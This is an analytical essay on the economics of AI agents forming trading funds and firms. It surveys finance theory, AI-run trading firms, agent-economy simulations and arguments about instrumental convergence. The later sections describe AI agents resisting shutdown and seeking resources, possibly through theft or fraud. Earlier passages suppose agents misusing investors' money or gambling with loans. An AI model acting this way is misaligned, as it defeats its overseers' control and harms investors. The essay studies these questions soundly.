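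Broader evidence on falling returns is harder to interpret. Joseph Chen and colleagues reported in 2004 that larger American mutual funds earned lower returns, especially if they bought shares in small companies. *What drives mutual fund asset concentration?* (2008) instead found that returns in 2005 were essentially independent of size, at about 0.67% a month, and took this as a sign of constant returns to scale. But Berk and Green's model predicts the same pattern, because the best managers attract the most money until investors expect the same return from every fund. Comparing large funds with small ones therefore can't show what would happen to a particular fund if it doubled in size.

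Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model treats funds incorrectly after investment gains or losses have moved them away from their best size. The criticism concerns changes over time, so it does not affect the comparison of sizes in the table.

Outside capital also can't make every agent profitable, because returns fall as an agent manages more money. Suppose an agent's excess return starts at 4% and falls at the same rate. It earns the most when it manages $200,000, where its excess return is 2%, or $4,000. That is less than its fixed cost of $5,000, so it should close however much money people offer it.

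### Other ways to reach the same size

Fixed costs and falling returns determine how much money the agent should manage. The calculation would be the same whether one person owned all $500,000 or the agent had borrowed most of it.

Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, explained when a company's value doesn't depend on how much of its money comes from lenders and how much from shareholders. Suppose two companies each earn $12,000 a year, and one owes its lenders $4,000 of that in interest. An investor who buys a tenth of the debt-free company receives $1,200 a year. An investor who buys a tenth of the indebted company's shares and a tenth of its debt receives $800 plus $400, which is also $1,200. If the two packages had different prices, investors would sell the more expensive one and buy the cheaper one until the prices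 matched, so the two companies would be worth the same.

Rubinstein (2003) describes this result as an extension, to uncertain conditions, of Irving Fisher's 1930 idea that a firm can separate its production and financing decisions. According to the magazine CFO, the result requires perfect markets, no taxes and no bankruptcy costs. Under those conditions, an optimising agent would choose its size and then have no reason to prefer a fund to any other source of money.

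A loan could get the agent started with less outside money. If the agent earned a steady excess return of 10% and could borrow at the 5% that the index fund returns, it would break even with a loan of $40,000, because a borrower keeps the whole excess return after interest. It would need $200,000 in a fund that paid it a fifth of the gains. The lender may not agree, though, because a 20% fall in the portfolio would wipe out the agent's own $10,000.

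The agent could sell its research instead of managing other people's money. Sixteen subscribers paying $250 a year would also cover the missing $4,000. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that market prices must remain inaccurate enough to reward people who do such research. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from paying for information, so nobody would collect it, and prices would have nothing to reflect.

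Their argument also links *a* to *F*. If research becomes cheaper for everyone, more traders do it, prices become more accurate and the excess return shrinks, so cheap research by itself needn't make anyone rich. Suppose many copies of one model can each exploit the opportunity in the table, and each has $50,000 and a fixed cost of $500. When eighteen copies trade, they have $900,000 in total and the excess return is 1%, so each earns exactly $500 and has no gain after costs. A nineteenth copy would lose money.

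Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compared selling information to traders with selling them shares in a portfolio that the seller builds using it. The second method is essentially a fund. A direct seller can't control how buyers use the information, and when they trade on it heavily, prices move and reveal it to people who haven't paid. A fund manager can limit this by choosing how much to trade. But when all the buyers are alike and each pays in proportion to what they buy, selling the information directly can capture more of its value to them. In that case, the better method depends on how much prices reveal. If the seller can use more complex prices, such as an entry fee plus a charge per share, the fund always earns more.

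This is one of the few results that favour a fund rather than just more capital. But it applies to a seller with a monopoly on the information, and Admati and Pfleiderer add that it may not hold when buyers have private information of their own and can trade several risky assets. An agent that runs on a widely available model may not have a monopoly on anything it works out from public data.

An agent could also work for somebody who already has capital, and a new trading firm, Vest Labs, offers human traders a similar arrangement. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Portal Ventures-backed Vest raises $13 million to build a proprietary trading firm*, reports that traders who qualify use the company's money to trade perpetual futures (contracts on a price with no expiry date), and that Vest takes a share of their profits. The traders get the scale without finding investors. An AI agent might not have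 to look for such an employer, because the company that owns it may have billions of dollars to invest.

Investors could also keep their own money and rent the software. The start-up Catalyst raised $30 million to build AI trading agents for everyday investors (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sequoia-backed Catalyst raises $30 million to build AI trading agents*). Subscriptions from 10,000 customers can pay for the research while each customer's capital stays in a separate account. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who use AI to write their own trading programs or hand their share portfolios to AI agents. Despite the headline, a person who invests only their own savings this way isn't running a fund.

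### Why the source of the money matters

In *The Modigliani-Miller Propositions After Thirty Years*, Miller (1988) recalled "often bitter controversy" over his work with Modigliani. Real markets don't meet their conditions, and much of the later research on finance is about which departures from those conditions give people a reason to prefer one source of money to another.

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling focused on conflicts between a manager and outside investors. Suppose a manager can spend $1,000 of his company's money on a grander office that is worth only $600 to him. If he owns the whole company, he won't do it, because he would lose $400. Once he has sold half the shares, he bears only $500 of the cost, so he buys the office. Investors expect this and pay less for their shares, so he ends up bearing the $400 loss himself. He would therefore gain by paying less than $400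 for an audit that convinced them he couldn't buy the office. An AI agent might similarly spend investors' money on computing for some other task.

Loans create a different conflict. Suppose an agent has $10,000 of its own and a loan of $90,000. It can keep the $100,000 safe, or take a gamble that has a 40% chance of turning it into $200,000 and otherwise loses everything. The gamble leaves $80,000 on average, which is $20,000 less than playing safe. The agent may still prefer to gamble if it doesn't have to repay the loan after losing, because a 40% chance of keeping $110,000 is worth $44,000 on average, whereas playing safe leaves it $10,000. A fund that pays its manager a share of the gains but doesn't charge the manager for losses creates a milder version of the same temptation.

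Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf described in 1984 how even an honest manager may struggle to raise money if it knows more than the investors do. Suppose an agent owns a trading program that is equally likely to be worth $150,000 or $50,000, and only the agent knows which. It needs $100,000 for a project that will be worth $120,000. Investors value the program at the average, $100,000, so they expect the combined business to be worth $220,000 and ask for 100/220 of it, or about 45%. An agent with the good program would then keep about $147,000 of a business worth $270,000, which is less than the $150,000 it started with. It gives up the project, and investors who understand this take an offer of shares as a sign of the bad program.

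A loan would solve the problem here, because even the worse business would be worth $170,000 and could repay $100,000. Myers and Majluf therefore expected companies to use their own savings first, then borrow, and sell new shares last. A fund avoids part of the problem because its investors buy into a portfolio of securities that have market prices, so they don't have to value the manager's program, though they still have to judge whether the manager is any good.

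Douglas Diamond's 1984 theory explains why savers might use an intermediary. If a thousand people lend to one business and each spends $100 checking on it, they spend $100,000 on work that one of them could do for $100. They can appoint somebody to check for everyone, but then they need a way to make sure that person does the job. Diamond's solution is for the intermediary to spread the money over many borrowers. If each loan has a 90% chance of repayment and the outcomes are independent, between 870 and 930 of a thousand loans will almost always be repaid. The intermediary can therefore safely promise savers a fixed sum and accept a heavy penalty for failing to pay it, so they needn't watch how it works. The theory describes a bank better than an investment fund, whose owners share the losses as well as the gains, but it shows how pooling loans can replace savers' supervision of the intermediary.

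Bengt Holmstrom and Jean Tirole added in 1997 that a manager often needs to put in some of its own money before anyone else will contribute. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and pays $150,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 90% if the manager is careful and 50% if it is careless, but carelessness saves the manager effort worth $20,000. Care raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so the manager will be careful only if its share of a success is at least $50,000. This leaves at most $100,000 for outsiders if the project succeeds, which is worth $90,000 on average. They won't put in more than that, so the manager has to find the other $10,000, even though a carefully managed project pays $135,000 on average.

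Supervision can replace the missing stake. If a supervisor watches the manager closely enough to cut the benefit of carelessness to $10,000, a $25,000 share is enough to keep the manager careful. The outsiders' part is then worth $112,500 on average, and they can finance the whole project if supervision costs no more than $12,500. In Holmstrom and Tirole's theory, the supervisor also needs a stake, to make sure it keeps watch.

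### When the manager is software

Inspection matters especially for AI agents because many of them will have little or no money to put at risk. Investors can't review everything a human manager does in a day, but they could demand a complete record of an agent's trades and messages and cap its spending on computing. In the last example, such a record would replace the supervisor at a lower cost.

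Investors can't necessarily trust a program they have inspected, though, because inspection can't settle what its goal is. The company that operates the agent can also replace the program or change its instructions afterward. Investors would need proof that the program they checked is the one now trading, and they would still depend on the honesty of the people who control it.

Judging skill may become easier too, since investors can run copies of a program on the same problems. But tests on past markets are unreliable for a language model whose training data may include what happened next, and live results take time. In Berk and Green's model, which uses figures chosen to roughly match how long real funds survive and how investors respond to their results, it takes about eleven years of returns for a manager's record to count as much as investors' initial beliefs.

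Investors can be less patient than that. Fortune's *Can an A.I. hedge fund beat the market?* (2020) described a manager named Flowers, who began trading in 2017 with $1 million of his and his partners' money and lost all of it in about six months. He said his automated system then made about 60% in 2018. He opened a hedge fund in January 2019, and by August 2020 it managed about $30 million. On Berk and Green's figures, a year that beats expectations by 50 percentage points should raise the estimate of what a manager's skill adds each year by only about four points.

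Copying also makes track records harder to interpret. If a developer starts 1,024 trading programs that each have an even chance of beating the market in any given year, about one of them will beat it ten years in a row by luck. Luck affects human managers' records too, but few people could afford to hire a thousand managers and advertise only the winner. An honest record would have to include every copy the developer ran.

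Inspection creates a problem peculiar to software managers, because an investor who could read the program closely enough to be sure it worked could also run it without paying for it. An independent auditor might avoid this problem by testing the program and telling investors only the result. Diamond's argument supports using an auditor, since one inspection could serve the investors in every fund that used the same program. But his argument that pooling loans makes them safer would weaken if copies of one model chose all the loans, because they may make the same mistake in all of them and the outcomes would no longer be independent.

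Copying could also undermine the manager's reward. In Berk and Green's model, managers collect the gains because nobody else has their skill. If anyone can rent the same AI model, an agent that runs on it has no scarce skill to sell, and more of the gain would go to whoever controls something scarce, such as private data or the AI model itself. A fund needs an agent that investors can trust and can't easily replace, but making software more open makes it easier both to trust and to replace. The law on whether software can take investors' money is another obstacle.

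### A trading firm with one person

Brian Kelly's firm Bracket22 is an example of AI agents reducing *F*, which lowers the break-even point. Hedgeweek's *Bracket22’s AI-only hedge fund model cuts costs*, drawing on a CNBC report, says that Kelly's earlier cryptocurrency hedge fund employed seven or eight people, with labour-related costs that he put at about $5 million a year. Bracket22 runs on AI agents that cost him between $30,000 and $40,000 a year. One does technical analysis, another works on quantitative strategies and a third coordinates the rest. Kelly makes the final decisions and invests only his own capital. He designed the agents' roles and chose the source of capital, so the case is evidence about costs but not about what AI agents would choose.

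At an excess return of 5%, break-even capital falls from $100 million to $0.8 million. Few people have $100 million to invest, but a successful trader may well have $0.8 million and so could do without outside investors. However, the lower figure leaves out Kelly's own time, which Berk and Green would count as a fixed cost. If he could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere, break-even capital would be $6.8 million.

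The 5% is also only an assumption. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, a Chinese account of the firm, says Kelly has disclosed its costs but not its returns. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, his excess return should shrink if his competitors cut their costs too. If it fell to 0.5%, break-even capital would rise back to $8 million.

AI does not always make research cheap, either. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Situational Awareness spends that amount, about $18 million a year, on Anthropic's Claude models, and that it lost 65% in a quarter. At an excess return of 5%, covering that bill alone would take $360 million of capital. Investors can choose how much to spend on research, and large investors have a reason to spend more. If another $100,000 of computing raised the excess return from 5% to 6%, the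 gain would exceed the cost for anyone investing more than $10 million. Competition could therefore keep fixed costs high even as the price of a given analysis falls.

Some small AI-centred firms also raise outside money. Epicenter Capital has three people and an AI system called Eve, and Advisor Perspectives' *Meet Eve, AI Brain Behind Ex-Coatue Trader's Fund* (2026) reports that the firm is backed by the billionaire founders of Coatue Management. Epicenter's founder, Rahul Kishore, had worked at Coatue for eight years, so these investors knew him much better than strangers would.

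Low costs alone don't explain why a manager would turn away outside investors. In the falling-returns example, the best size is $500,000 whether the fixed cost is $5,000 or $50, so an agent with $10,000 would still gain by managing other people's money. It would be better off without investors only if it had enough capital of its own or if dealing with them cost too much. Wallstreetcn stresses the second reason. Kelly doesn't have to explain losses to clients, whereas a firm that invests clients' money has to record who approved each trade, why, and who is responsible if it goes wrong. Replacing the analysts with AI agents doesn't remove those duties.

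## Programs that traded, hired and formed firms, 1980 to 2022

Decades before language models could run a business, researchers wrote programs that bid for work, paid each other and grouped themselves into firms. These programs weren't trained on text, so they couldn't have learned to do this from business books, as a language model might. But their designers supplied a great deal, and wrote some of the institutions into the rules.

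### Contracts without prices

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a way for a network of computers to divide up a problem without a central controller. A computer with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement with a brief description of the task, the eligibility requirements, what a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor, does the work and reports the result. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself. If the original manager cancels the contract, the subcontracts end too.

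Smith tried this on a simulated network that tracked vehicles over a large area. One manager had plenty of processing power but no sensors, so it requested bids from computers in its area that had them. The sensor computers favored the nearest manager because nearby links were more reliable, while the manager selected for a good spread of positions and sensor types. In Smith's sample messages, a bidder lists three sensors and the award tells it to use two.

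Smith built subcontracting into the system, and only the pattern of who worked for whom emerged as it ran. It is also hardly subcontracting in the economic sense. The network is more like the departments of one firm than a market, because bids describe abilities without giving prices and all the computers serve the same goal. A contractor gains nothing from winning a contract, so it has no reason to exaggerate its abilities or skimp on the work.

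Transaction costs still mattered, because announcements used network capacity and managers had to process bids. Smith used the eligibility rules to reduce pointless replies, and let a manager skip the bidding when the right contractor was already known. When most computers were busy, idle ones could announce their availability instead of managers announcing tasks. Tasks also had to be fairly large, or handing them out would take more effort than it saved. A manager that received no bids could do the work itself once it was free, but it never compared the effort of doing so with the effort of hiring.

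Tuomas Sandholm added that comparison in 1993, in a version for delivery companies. Each company's dispatch centre calculated how much a delivery would add to its costs. If a delivery would cost one centre $90 and another $60, both gain from a subcontract at any price in between. This is full subcontracting, between independent parties and for a price, but again the designer built it into the system.

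### Why programs might form firms

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs should own and trade the computing resources they use. The owners of memory and processor time would charge programs for using them, and those programs would pass the cost on to their own customers, perhaps with a royalty for the programs' authors. Miller and Drexler called this an agoric system, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Nobody had built one, partly, they thought, because keeping accounts isn't worth the trouble in a small system.

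They expected firms to form in such a market for the reason Coase gave. Each sale involves some advertising, negotiation and accounting, and a very small program may not earn enough per sale to pay for them. Suppose answering a query is worth 1 unit more to the customer than it costs to produce, and agreeing a deal costs 5 units. A program that sells one answer per deal loses 4 units each time, while a group that sells a hundred answers in one deal gains 95. The group would divide its income by simple rules, because bargaining over every internal step would bring back the costs of making deals.

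The amount of market activity would therefore depend on the size of the programs. The smallest would neither bargain nor keep accounts. Larger ones would keep accounts to help them plan, and negotiation would be worthwhile only for the largest. Miller and Drexler thought that competition would gradually set these boundaries.

Another reason for firms was that most programs are too simple to bargain. A large, sophisticated program could bargain on behalf of many small ones, much as an employer saves its workers from having to find customers. But programs sheltered this way couldn't sell their services on the open market, so Miller and Drexler suggested that many small programs could instead share a specialist to handle their business dealings and split its cost. The simplicity of programs is therefore at least as good a reason for delegation as for firms.

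Thomas Malone, who compared human organisations with computer networks, was more optimistic about markets. He argued that programs needn't guard against cheats, because designers can build honest ones. Miller and Drexler accepted this for programs written by a single person or team. In an open network, however, different programmers would want to profit at each other's expense, and programs that evolved under competition might exploit their partners even if no programmer intended it. They thought a system that assumed honesty would work only "roughly speaking, within a single firm". Economic theory makes much the same distinction between copies that share a goal and agents that work for different owners.

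Miller and Drexler also expected programs to invest. Some would pay to speed up code that seemed likely to be used heavily, in return for a share of the savings. They would lose their capital if demand was too low. Programs might also buy hardware, or hire people for work that needs human knowledge. Such a program would be a fund only if it pooled money from several others.

### The Hayek machine

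Eric Baum built an economy of programs in the 1990s and named it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He was trying to fix a problem in John Holland's earlier classifier systems, in which simple rules bid for the chance to act. Several rules could be active when a reward arrived, and they usually shared it, so a rule could make money by being active at the right moment even if what it did was harmful.

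*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a population of small programs, called agents, that each have some money. One agent at a time owns the whole puzzle. Before each turn, every agent works out what position its moves would produce and estimates what that position would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, makes its moves and collects any reward. It then receives the winning bid in the next auction. An owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

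The figures below come from a solution to Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which players slide cars around a crowded grid to free one particular car. Four agents, here called A to D, solved it in five turns for a reward of 13.

| Turn | Owner | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6.75 | 7.37 from B | 0.62 |
| 2 | B | 7.37 | 9.21 from C | 1.84 |
| 3 | C | 9.21 | 13.74 from D | 4.53 |
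| 4 | D | 13.74 | 13.85 from itself | 0.11 |
| 5 | D | 13.85 | 13.00 reward | −0.85 |

Nobody owned the puzzle before A, so A's payment leaves the economy. The gains add up to 6.25, the reward minus that payment. Payments between agents only move money around, so the group can gain only by solving puzzles. D bid slightly too much and lost 0.74 overall, although it made a profit on other puzzles.

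Only the last owner collects the reward, but A, B and C also earn money because each left the puzzle in a position that the next agent was willing to pay for. Agents that tend to leave the puzzle in a worse state receive low bids and eventually go broke. Because the agents work one after another and each sells the result of its own moves, this avoids the difficulty in Alchian and Demsetz's theory of teams, where nobody can tell who contributed what.

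The designers also built in a way to finance new agents. An agent that has more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a slightly altered copy of itself, gives it the starting sum, and takes about a tenth of its later profits. If an agent's money falls below the starting sum, the system removes it and returns whatever is left to its creator. The copy's starting capital comes from a single backer, and neither agent chooses the terms. Varying the creator's share of profits between zero and a quarter hardly affected performance.

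In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum described an earlier version and explained that the prices were meant to let a new agent enter the market only if it expected to do better than its direct competitors. The population should then improve as agents come and go.

The later version did best at copying a stack of coloured blocks. It could move only the top block of a stack, had three stacks to work with, and earned a reward only for a finished copy. Its population of a thousand or more agents specialised: a few cleared wrongly placed blocks off the copy, most added blocks to it, and others declared the job finished. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could solve stacks of at most eight. Baum and Durdanovic had helped the system by supplying a function that counted the correctly placed blocks.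 Without it, the system solved stacks of about 50. Over several runs it also solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, but no more than nine in any one run.

Selection for profit produced useful cooperation only because the researchers had closed off easier ways to make money. Cooperation collapsed when they weakened the rules. In one test they picked the winner of each auction by lottery, with better odds for higher bids, so an owner could lose the puzzle even if it bid the most. That system never solved a problem with more than six blocks. When agents could get money from nowhere, sometimes because of a bug, they did so and stopped working together on the puzzles. When taxes drained too much money, the population decayed into more or less random programs.

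The division of labour in the Hayek machine emerged without instructions, and hundreds of agents could act in sequence on a single problem. But they couldn't form firms, because they dealt with each other only by auction, one turn at a time, and had no way to agree on a lasting arrangement or put one agent in charge of another. Baum and Durdanovic imagined an economy in which agents would also buy and sell information, but hadn't worked out how to build it. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Su and colleagues applied the same payment rule to agents that run on language models.

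### Firms that grow and collapse

Axtell (1999), in *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents*, gave simulated workers the option of forming firms. If the members of a firm put in a total effort of *E*, they produce

*O* = *aE* + *bE*²,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The squared term means that people produce more together than apart. If *a* and *b* are both 1, for example, one unit of effort produces 2 and two units produce 6. The firm divides its output equally among its *N* members. A member who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, has a satisfaction of

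(*O*/*N*)ᶿ × (1 − *e*)¹⁻ᶿ.

The first part is income and the second is leisure. θ measures how much someone cares about income compared with leisure, and it varies from person to person. The simulation repeatedly picks a person at random. That person works out the best level of effort for staying put, moving to a neighbouring firm and starting a new one, then chooses the option that gives the most satisfaction.

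A simplified case shows why firms grow too large. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1 and everyone values income and leisure equally, so people can rank their options by multiplying income by leisure. Each member chooses the effort that is best for them, given what the others do.

| Members | Effort of each | Total output | Income of each | Income × leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
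| 2 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.57 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 2.75 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

People do best in pairs, but a third person working alone still gains by joining a pair, getting 0.44 instead of 0.38. A fourth and fifth also gain by joining, though each newcomer leaves the existing members slightly worse off. With six members, everyone would be better off working alone.

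The cause is free riding, or shirking, as in the two-partner example. If every member of a ten-person firm put in effort of 0.65, each would score 1.71 instead of 0.28. The technology therefore favours large firms, but equal sharing gives their members too little reason to work.

A collapse spreads in Axtell's model because people differ in how much they value income. Those who value it most work hardest, and they gain the most by leaving once their colleagues slack off. Their departure lowers output for everyone else, so others leave too. Those who leave join smaller firms or start new ones, which grow until the same thing happens again. Individual firms keep growing and collapsing, but the distribution of firm sizes becomes stable.

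That distribution resembles the real one, with many small firms and a few enormous ones. In American data, Axtell found a Zipf distribution, in which the number of firms with at least *s* workers is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. For every hundred firms with at least ten workers, about ten have at least a hundred. Science News reported that this pattern barely changed over ten years, although individual firms moved up and down within it. It also reported that the pattern held even when Axtell counted self-employed people as firms.

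The match is only modest evidence that free riding is what limits real firms, because other processes can produce a similar distribution. For example, it can come from models that have no workers, effort or leisure, in which firms grow or shrink by random percentages and never fall below some minimum size.

Axtell supplied the increasing returns, the equal shares and the option to join or found a firm. The workers' choices produced the firms' sizes and cycles of growth and collapse. The workers couldn't invent the remedies that the theory of teams suggests, such as appointing an owner, paying people according to effort or dismissing those who do nothing. If they could have, the firms might have lasted much longer.

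AI agents that shared a goal would again have no reason to shirk. Ten copies all trying to maximize their combined score would choose an effort of 0.65, and in this model they would have no reason to stop at ten members.

Workers in Axtell's model don't need money to start a firm. CoMSES's *Emergent Firms Model*, a later extension, requires workers to have cash before they change jobs and adds a lender that creates credit for everyone. It can be used to study how access to capital affects the economy, but it doesn't show how an investment fund might arise, because the designers built in the lender.

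### Learning to trade and sign contracts

More recent experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring it more reward. In 2022 Michael Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind placed learning agents in a simulated landscape with apple and banana trees. Some agents were better at producing apples but preferred to eat bananas, and for others it was the reverse. Each agent could offer to swap some number of apples for some number of bananas, or the other way round. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the simulation carried out the exchange.

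The agents learned to trade, and their prices responded to supply and demand roughly as textbooks predict. When apples became more plentiful, an apple bought fewer bananas. Prices also differed between regions if one had more of a fruit than another. Some agents then learned to buy fruit where it was cheap, carry it to another region and sell it for more. Nobody had assigned them the role of merchant or mentioned it to them, so this is a fairly clear case of agents choosing an economic role themselves. But each merchant worked alone with its own goods, and no firms or funds appeared.

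Trade itself needed a lot of help from the researchers, who built in the different skills and tastes that made it worthwhile and the actions for making offers. Exchange was automatic, so an agent couldn't take the fruit without giving something in return. Even then, whether trade emerged depended on details such as the rewards, the form of the offers, the design of the agents' neural networks, and whether agents could eat the goods they traded. Trade is hard to learn by trial and error partly because an offer brings no reward until another agent makes a matching one. If two agents each make the right offer at random 1% of the time, their offers will coincide only once in 10,000 attempts on average.

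In work first released the same year, Andreas Haupt, Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues let reinforcement-learning agents make contracts with each other. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, and the others accept or reject it. If they all accept, the simulation enforces the rule.

One of their test settings involved cleaning up pollution that everyone suffers from. Suppose there are three agents, and removing a piece of rubbish costs the cleaner 2 but benefits each of the three by 1. Without a contract nobody cleans, because the cleaner would lose 1. If the other two each agree to pay the cleaner 0.75 per piece, the cleaner gains 0.5 and each of the others gains 0.25.

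Haupt and colleagues proved that, with such contracts, the agents achieve the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium of the kind they studied, provided that everyone can observe everything and the agents have a wide enough range of contracts to choose from. In experiments with simulated traffic, pollution and shared resources, agents with contracts also earned more in total than agents without them. Learning to use the contracts was difficult, so the researchers had the agents practise acting under various contracts before they settled which ones to sign.

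The researchers decided what a contract could reward, such as removing rubbish, and the agents chose only the amount and whether to accept. The simulation recorded every relevant action and made sure that everyone paid. If contracts can cover every action and nobody can break them, owners have no hidden effort to police and suppliers don't have to fear hold-up. On those theories, the agents would have had little to gain from forming a firm even if the researchers had made it possible.

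## From seeking resources to building institutions: the argument from 2008 to 2025

The designers of the Contract Net and the Hayek machine gave their programs a goal and a short list of possible actions. Philosophers and AI researchers have also asked what an AI agent would do if we knew almost nothing about its goal. Their best-known claim is that nearly any optimiser would seek money and other resources, because these help with nearly any goal. People use firms and funds to gather and manage resources, but we would need several more premises to conclude that optimisers would create them too.

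### From almost any goal to more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would seek more computing power to play better, and it would resist being switched off, since it can't win games while off. All computing and physical action takes space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. Omohundro noted that a system could get them by trade or discovery, but also by theft, fraud or force, and that human laws push people towards the peaceful methods. The need for resources therefore doesn't by itself favour trade over theft.

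The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom held that some instrumental goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. The thesis can apply even to modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use any spare resources to count them again, as long as recounting doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about.

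This argument matters for agents with goals other than making money. For example, an agent given $100,000 and told to find a new antibiotic might decide to make more money before it starts looking. Suleyman's test doesn't depend on the argument, because making money is already the agent's assigned goal.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of the thesis. They used a standard model, the Markov decision process, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the odds of each possible next state. Every state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward over time.

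Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can stay forever in state A or state B. Shutdown, A and B carry rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in an order we don't know, so there are six possible assignments. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will go wherever the 3 is, so it shuts down in two of the six cases and enters the room in the other four.

Turner and colleagues proved this for a large class of such models. Suppose the options behind one choice include a copy of the options behind another, with only the names of the states changed, and the agent can't reach any of these options by another route. Then, across all the ways of reassigning the rewards among the states, the choice with more options is best at least as often as the other. Since shutting down usually leaves an agent with no options, optimal agents tend to avoid it.

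"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defined an agent's power in a state as roughly the best average reward it could get from then on, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* such states, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from ten to a hundred adds only 0.08. Such an agent has a good reason to keep a few options open but might not give up much to gain a hundredth option.

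The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world whose current state they can always observe. It also gives every assignment of rewards equal weight, although designers usually try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues point out. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies that real systems learn. But even for optimal agents, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that those that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources. Their theorem is about options, and money is only one way for an agent to have more options.

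### Useful to have, costly to get

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

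Gallow then asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or allow more choices later, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources. As an example of the lean towards more choices, suppose an agent is offered five different prizes on successive days and can take only one. The first has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait. The same lean can favour playing Russian roulette if the agent gets another decision each time it survives a round.

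Part of Gallow's case is that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. This is weaker evidence against resource-seeking than it seems. Suppose an agent can spend its money now on one of ten things, or invest it and choose from a hundred things next year. If each of these 110 plans is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 91% chance that the favourite starts with investing. Gallow's finding about later choices allows for this. How often getting resources opens up more options than it closes off depends on the situation.

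Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the thesis more generally. Tarsney describes an agent's position by all the combinations of odds it could give to different outcomes. Suppose one position lets the agent bring about every combination available from a second position, and also adjust the odds in any direction from each of those combinations. Then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the first position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Money might improve an agent's position in this way, but Tarsney calls the link somewhat tenuous because it assumes that money helps with every possible end.

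Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that fears only one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. In business, an agent that mainly fears bankruptcy might buy insurance, while one that must reach $1 million might put the same money into a risky venture.

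Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about an agent with a real chance of nearly absolute power, and may predict rather little about one with many rivals. Firms and funds operate among many rivals, so even this defence gives only weak guidance about them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. He says money would help him with many aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The same may be true of language models. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do with money and tools, but it suggests that we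 shouldn't treat the goals of language models as random.

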